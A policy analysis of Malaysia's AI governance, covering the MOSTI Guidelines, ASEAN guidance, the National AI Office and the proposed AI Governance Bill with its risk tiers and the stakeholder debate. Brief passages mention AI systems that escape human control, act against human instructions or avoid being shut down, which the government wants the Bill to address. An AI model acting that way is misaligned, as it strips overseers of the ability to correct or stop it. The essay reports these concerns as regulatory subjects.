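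Part A contains eight proposals on consumer protection and generative AI. Besides disclosure and liability, MOSTI suggests a legal definition, accuracy standards and special units within regulators to audit companies. Companies would also need users' explicit consent before training models on their data. The proposals are substantial, but they appear in the part for end users, who cannot put them into effect.

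ASEAN's 2024 guide also postponed generative AI, after describing six of its risks. An expanded guide in January 2025 returned to them: convincing mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, leaks of private data, and inherited bias (ASEAN, 2025). It is less strict than MOSTI on training data, since it treats consent as one of several legal grounds for using personal information. It is more useful to developers, with advice on deliberately attacking a system to find its faults, filtering its inputs and outputs, and giving deployers information similar to a food ingredient label.

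ASEAN's model for dividing responsibility for AI is cloud computing, where providers and customers agree in advance who handles what. Such an agreement would help a bank whose chatbot vendor relies on a third company's model. So far, ASEAN has only suggested forums that might produce a voluntary framework for dividing these responsibilities.

The two also differ on extreme risks. MOSTI warns readers not to "invent imaginary dangers" about hostile machines, but twenty pages later it gives a full page to Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. ASEAN is more consistent. It asks policymakers to watch for AI that helps people build weapons, escapes human control or pursues harmful goals, but treats loss of control as a distant prospect. AI has become much more capable since January 2025, so that judgement should be reviewed.

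ASEAN deliberately limited the expanded guide's recommendations for policymakers to the regional level, with none for national governments. Malaysian developers can use the guide's safety practices, but Malaysia still has to set its own policy on consent, copyright and liability.

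## Why did Malaysia move from voluntary guidelines to a proposed AI law?

The government wants an AI law mainly because it thinks the existing rules differ too much between sectors and usually apply only after AI has caused harm. MOSTI raised the possibility of a law before it published the Guidelines, but the Ministry of Digital is writing the Bill. As of late November 2026, ministers were still describing what the Bill would contain.

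### MOSTI's case for regulation

In October 2023, while the Guidelines were still being prepared, Chang wrote on Facebook that they would be the foundation for regulating AI in Malaysia. He added that the government was considering whether it needed an AI Act, according to Asia Business Outlook's *Malaysia to lay down guidelines for AI governance*. In *Insight into Malaysia's Newly Launched AI Governance & Ethics Guidelines*, the law firm LHAG advised clients to follow the Guidelines early to ease the transition once laws arrived.

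In the Guidelines, MOSTI argues for regulation on consumer and economic grounds. It wants a "forward-looking regulatory framework" so that companies do not treat consumers as "laboratory experiments" for new technology. It also expects clear governance to attract investment, because researchers and businesses can plan around stable rules. The economic argument probably helped the case for regulation, since Malaysia wants to become an AI hub. But MOSTI also wants legislation to adapt as the technology changes, and companies find it harder to plan around a law that officials can easily change.

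MOSTI's town halls, interviews and survey produced a list of challenges for AI governance that included "institutional support & regulations". MOSTI also names regulators for single sectors, such as the central bank and the health ministry, and bodies that work across sectors, such as the data protection department and the cyber security agency. Responsibility was divided among them, and none of them was in charge of AI as a whole.

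### From MOSTI to the Ministry of Digital

Part B of the Guidelines has one page on an independent advisory body, which MOSTI proposed to study. The government instead set up the National AI Office (NAIO) on 12 December 2024, according to a speech published by the Ministry of Digital. NAIO is not independent, because it is part of that ministry, and it helps write the AI policy that an independent body could publicly criticise. It also has a promotional role. The International Science Council (2025) says NAIO aims to make Malaysia a key player in AI, both within ASEAN and globally.

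Since January 2025, NAIO has run seven working groups with 170 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, the deputy digital minister told Malay Mail. These groups give NAIO outside advice, but NAIO set them up itself. In November 2025, Sinar Project's *Leading regional AI governance* (2025) still called for an independent body to oversee AI safety, along with a public register of AI systems and a way to track complaints.

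The change of ministry led to some mixed messages. In May 2025, Chang said there were no plans yet for a law on AI misuse and called legislation a long-term objective with no timeline, according to Kamel (2025), in *MOSTI*. Six months later, the Digital Minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told Parliament that a Bill was almost drafted. Chang may simply have been speaking for a ministry that no longer led on the subject. NAIO had also taken over long-term planning by then. In July 2025, it opened a consultation on a National AI Action Plan for 2026–2030, the years after MOSTI's Roadmap (NAIO, 2025).

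### Guidance, standards and uptake

The National AI Office (NAIO) built its *Practical Guide* on the seven principles and improved on the Guidelines in a few ways. The guide separates deployers from end users, whom MOSTI groups together, and explicitly includes generative AI in its definition of AI. It also explains how a principle applies at different stages. For example, fairness requires a developer to collect representative data and later to choose an algorithm that does not perpetuate bias. The guide, which NAIO calls a "living document", is only guidance.

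For the bank in the loan example, a discussion paper on AI in finance from its regulator, Bank Negara Malaysia, may matter more. The regulator asked for feedback on the paper in 2025, and Rajah & Tann Asia's *Bank Negara Malaysia issues discussion paper on artificial intelligence* suggested that the responses could shape future rules for the sector.

On 10 March 2026 Gobind launched MY-AI Standards, a national platform for developing AI standards and putting them into practice. CyberSecurity Malaysia built it with support from NAIO, the Department of Standards and SIRIM, and the project has 12 months to show progress, according to KPMG's *From capacity to capability* (2026). The platform is only a first step toward technical standards, which could fix one of the Guidelines' main weaknesses by turning a word like "transparency" into something an auditor can test.

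There is little evidence of how many organisations follow the Guidelines. Chang said in May 2025 that all the stakeholders MOSTI consulted had agreed to comply, but Kamel doesn't say how many there were or what they had changed. A company can agree to voluntary guidelines without changing what it does. Better data would be hard to collect because the Guidelines leave companies to assess themselves. The government's public case for a law therefore isn't based on any measured failure of the voluntary approach.

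### From "nearly complete" to "pre-drafting"

The Bill seemed to get further from completion between November 2025 and July 2026. On 24 November 2025, Gobind told Parliament that drafting was nearly complete (The Star, *Bill to regulate AI risks nearly complete, says Gobind*, 2025). In February 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that the Bill was at an early drafting stage and that a special parliamentary committee would review it, according to Marketing-Interactive. When NAIO released its consultation paper in July, the trade association BSA (2026) thanked it for consulting at the "pre-drafting stage".

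These statements probably refer to different documents. The Malay-language site Warta Oriental reported that Gobind had received a first draft but that the ministry had asked for more study to strengthen it. The government had also sought consultants to support the Bill's development from start to finish, through MyDIGITAL's *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill*.

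NAIO published the consultation paper on 10 July 2026 and gave the public until 31 July to respond, a short time for a law that would affect every sector. In *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026), the consultancy Access Partnership expected formal drafting from August to October and presentation to Parliament in November or December. On 10 September Gobind allowed for a delay, saying he would table the Bill by the first quarter of 2027 (The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026)). By 5 October the expected date was early 2027 (The Star's *Gobind* (2026)).

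### What the Bill would require

The Bill would cover AI systems sold, put into service, designed, developed or used in Malaysia. It would also cover any system used by a deployer established there, even if the computers are abroad. Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), a law firm that summarised the consultation paper, lists exemptions for personal or household use and for systems used solely for national defence or security. A person who asks a chatbot for recipes would have no duties, but a restaurant that uses the same chatbot to answer customers would.

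The proposed law would replace the Guidelines' three groups with two regulated roles, developers and deployers. A developer is anyone who materially shapes what a system can do, including a company that adapts or integrates another company's model. A deployer decides whether, where and how to use the system. One organisation can be both, and its responsibility would depend on how much control it has, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

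#### Three tiers of risk

The risk framework starts from four kinds of harm: death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty under the Constitution, and breach of any written law. The tiers are:

- **Unacceptable risk:** someone develops or deploys the system with intent to cause harm. The Bill would ban it.
- **High risk:** nobody intends harm, but the system creates a risk of it. Developers and deployers would have to assess and reduce the risk, keep documents and internal controls, monitor the system and provide human oversight.
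- **Low risk:** the system presents no foreseeable material harm. The general principles and lighter requirements would apply.

The European Act bans specific practices, while this proposal bans systems based on intent. That could make the top tier very small, since few companies intend to harm people and intent would be difficult to prove. The high-risk tier could be enormous because almost any system might contribute to a breach of some law. Its size would depend largely on how the authorities weigh the likelihood, severity, scale, duration and reversibility of the harm.

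#### The authority, incident reports and sandboxes

A new Central AI Authority would maintain the risk framework, investigate incidents, issue directions and help organisations comply. It could delegate powers to existing regulators, which the paper calls "sectoral leads". This would give the sector regulators on MOSTI's list a common set of rules for the first time. But Access Partnership warns that sectoral leads could impose inconsistent duties, which is the problem the Bill is supposed to solve.

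Developers and deployers would have to report AI incidents, including near misses. If a hospital's software recommended a dangerous dose and a nurse noticed in time, the hospital would still have to report it. The report would describe what happened, the foreseeable harm, the cause if known, and how the organisation responded. Members of the public could also complain to the Authority, which would keep a record of incidents and look for patterns.

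The Bill would also create sandboxes, which are supervised environments where companies can test AI without having to meet every requirement immediately. Either the Authority or a sectoral lead could run one. Baker McKenzie thinks smaller firms would benefit most, because they often lack the staff to deal with complicated rules.

Neither law firm mentions fines or prison terms in its summary. The final Bill may include penalties, but for now companies cannot estimate what they would face for a breach.

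#### Which of the seven principles would become duties?

Developers and deployers would have to show "due regard" for five principles, which means actively applying them in proportion to the system's risk and context. The table compares these principles with the seven in the Guidelines.

| Principle in the Guidelines | Equivalent in the proposed Bill |
|---|---|
| Fairness | No separate principle. It appears as one reason for using good data. |
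| Reliability, safety and control | Safety and security. Human control comes under human dignity. |
| Privacy and security | Responsible data governance, including lawful and secure handling of data. |
| Inclusiveness | None. |
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability, for systems with material effects. |
| Accountability | Clear accountability. Identifiable people must answer for a system. |
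| Pursuit of human benefit and happiness | Partly human dignity. Important decisions should stay open to human review. |

Transparency, accountability and safety would remain almost unchanged, and privacy would remain as part of data governance. Fairness and inclusiveness would be weakened the most, which is surprising because the government listed fairness first. It is also unclear how far anyone could enforce "due regard". BSA points out that the paper leaves the practical requirements to later regulations, codes and standards.

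#### The loan example under the Bill

The bank would be a deployer and the vendor a developer. If the bank adapted the scoring system itself, it would probably be both. The bank would have to consider transparency and keep important decisions open to human review, so the rejected applicant would have a better chance of getting an explanation and talking to a loan officer. The applicant could also complain to the Authority.

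The credit-scoring system might not count as high-risk, however. Refusing a loan doesn't cause death, injury or an obvious loss of constitutional liberty, so the system would have to qualify through the risk of breaking a written law, such as the Personal Data Protection Act. Access Partnership says the paper identifies clinical care, welfare, employment and critical infrastructure as likely high-risk areas. Credit is not among these examples. Rahmat Lim describes the list of harms as non-exhaustive, so the government could still add unfair refusal of credit. It should do so, because a biased scoring system can harm thousands of people without breaking any law that clearly applies to it.

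### The debate over the Bill

#### The government: prevention and consistency

In June 2026 Gobind said that existing laws and agencies would continue to deal with crime, consumer protection and intellectual property (Bernama's *AI Governance Bill To Ensure Human, Organisational Accountability* (2026)). He described the Bill as a preventive layer on top of them (The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026)). The consultation paper also warns of "differing standards and approaches" between sectors, as quoted in CyberPeace's *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It*.

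The argument for prevention is strong. In the loan example, a duty to test the scoring system could catch an error before it affected any applicant. But some of the gaps are in other statutes, which the government also plans to change. *Malaysia to introduce comprehensive legal framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Ong, Chia and Lim) lists updates to the data protection, evidence and contracts Acts, and a Cybercrime Bill to replace the Computer Crimes Act.

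#### Business: fewer systems and clearer limits

BSA represents software companies including Microsoft, Salesforce and OpenAI. It supports a risk-based approach but wants the law to apply strict duties to far fewer systems. Its best objection is to the "any written law" category, under which breaking rules on buying office supplies could be treated like breaking rules that prevent injury. BSA would remove or narrow this category and give the high-risk tier a closed list of uses. It also wants to delete the unacceptable tier, since the Penal Code already covers people who intend to cause harm.

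BSA's examples of high-risk decisions include credit, employment, housing and insurance, so the industry's proposal would protect the loan applicant more clearly than the government's. But a closed list becomes outdated. Gobind has argued that a safe system can become risky when someone modifies it, connects it to other systems or uses it on a different group of people. BSA proposes reviewing the list periodically, which would work only if the reviews kept up with the technology.

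The two sides are closer on incident reports. BSA says companies already report data breaches and cyber incidents, and that the paper sets no thresholds or deadlines for AI incidents. It wants mandatory reports only for high-risk uses, and a single report where several laws apply. On 24 November Gobind told Parliament that the Bill's mechanisms would work through existing sector channels to avoid overlap, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). This partly meets the request for a single report, but the Bill still needs a threshold, because without one companies might have to report every odd decision by a low-risk system such as a spam filter.

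#### Lawyers and professionals: who pays for the harm?

The most important disagreement is about liability. The consultation paper calls for clear accountability and redress, but the Medical Protection Society's *Proposed AI Governance Bill a vital step* criticises it for not explaining who is legally liable when AI contributes to harm. The society, which supports more than 4,000 healthcare professionals in Malaysia, wants liability divided between developers, deployers and users so that a doctor does not take all the blame for a defective diagnostic tool.

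BSA would place more responsibility on deployers. If a company uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk decision that the developer did not intend, BSA wants the company to take on the risk management duties. This is close to the stray comment about Salesforce in the Guidelines, and it would suit BSA's members, many of whom sell software to other businesses. The medical society also has an interest, since its members use these tools. Both are right that responsibility should depend on who controls the system, but a patient or loan applicant needs to know whom to sue. The Bill should at least specify this, even if developers and deployers then divide the cost between themselves.

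CyberPeace reports that law firms also asked for harsher penalties and clearer thresholds. One of them, Edwin Lee & Partners, asked how Malaysia would enforce the law against foreign developers and wanted a mechanism for international cooperation. This is a serious problem for Malaysia, which imports much of its AI. The government can more easily act against the Malaysian company that deploys a foreign model, but that company may be unable to inspect or repair the model.

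#### New subjects since the consultation

Since the consultation closed, ministers have talked about risks that neither law firm's summary of the paper mentions. In October the Digital Ministry said developers of children's chatbots would have to assess risks regularly and build in filters against harmful content, according to The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026). In June, Gobind had said the government did not intend to regulate AI output directly, but the purpose of a compulsory filter is to control output, even if it is technically a rule about design.

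Gobind also said in October that the Bill should address AI systems that act against human instructions or avoid being shut down (Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*). In November he said it should also cover crisis protocols for high-risk AI, including companion chatbots that could make children emotionally dependent. He added that the government was developing an AI Safety Institute to test systems and write safety standards.

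These additions strengthen BSA's case for a second consultation, on the text of the Bill, before it reaches Parliament. The government announced the proposals in October and November, so parents, child psychologists and AI safety researchers could hardly have commented on them in July.
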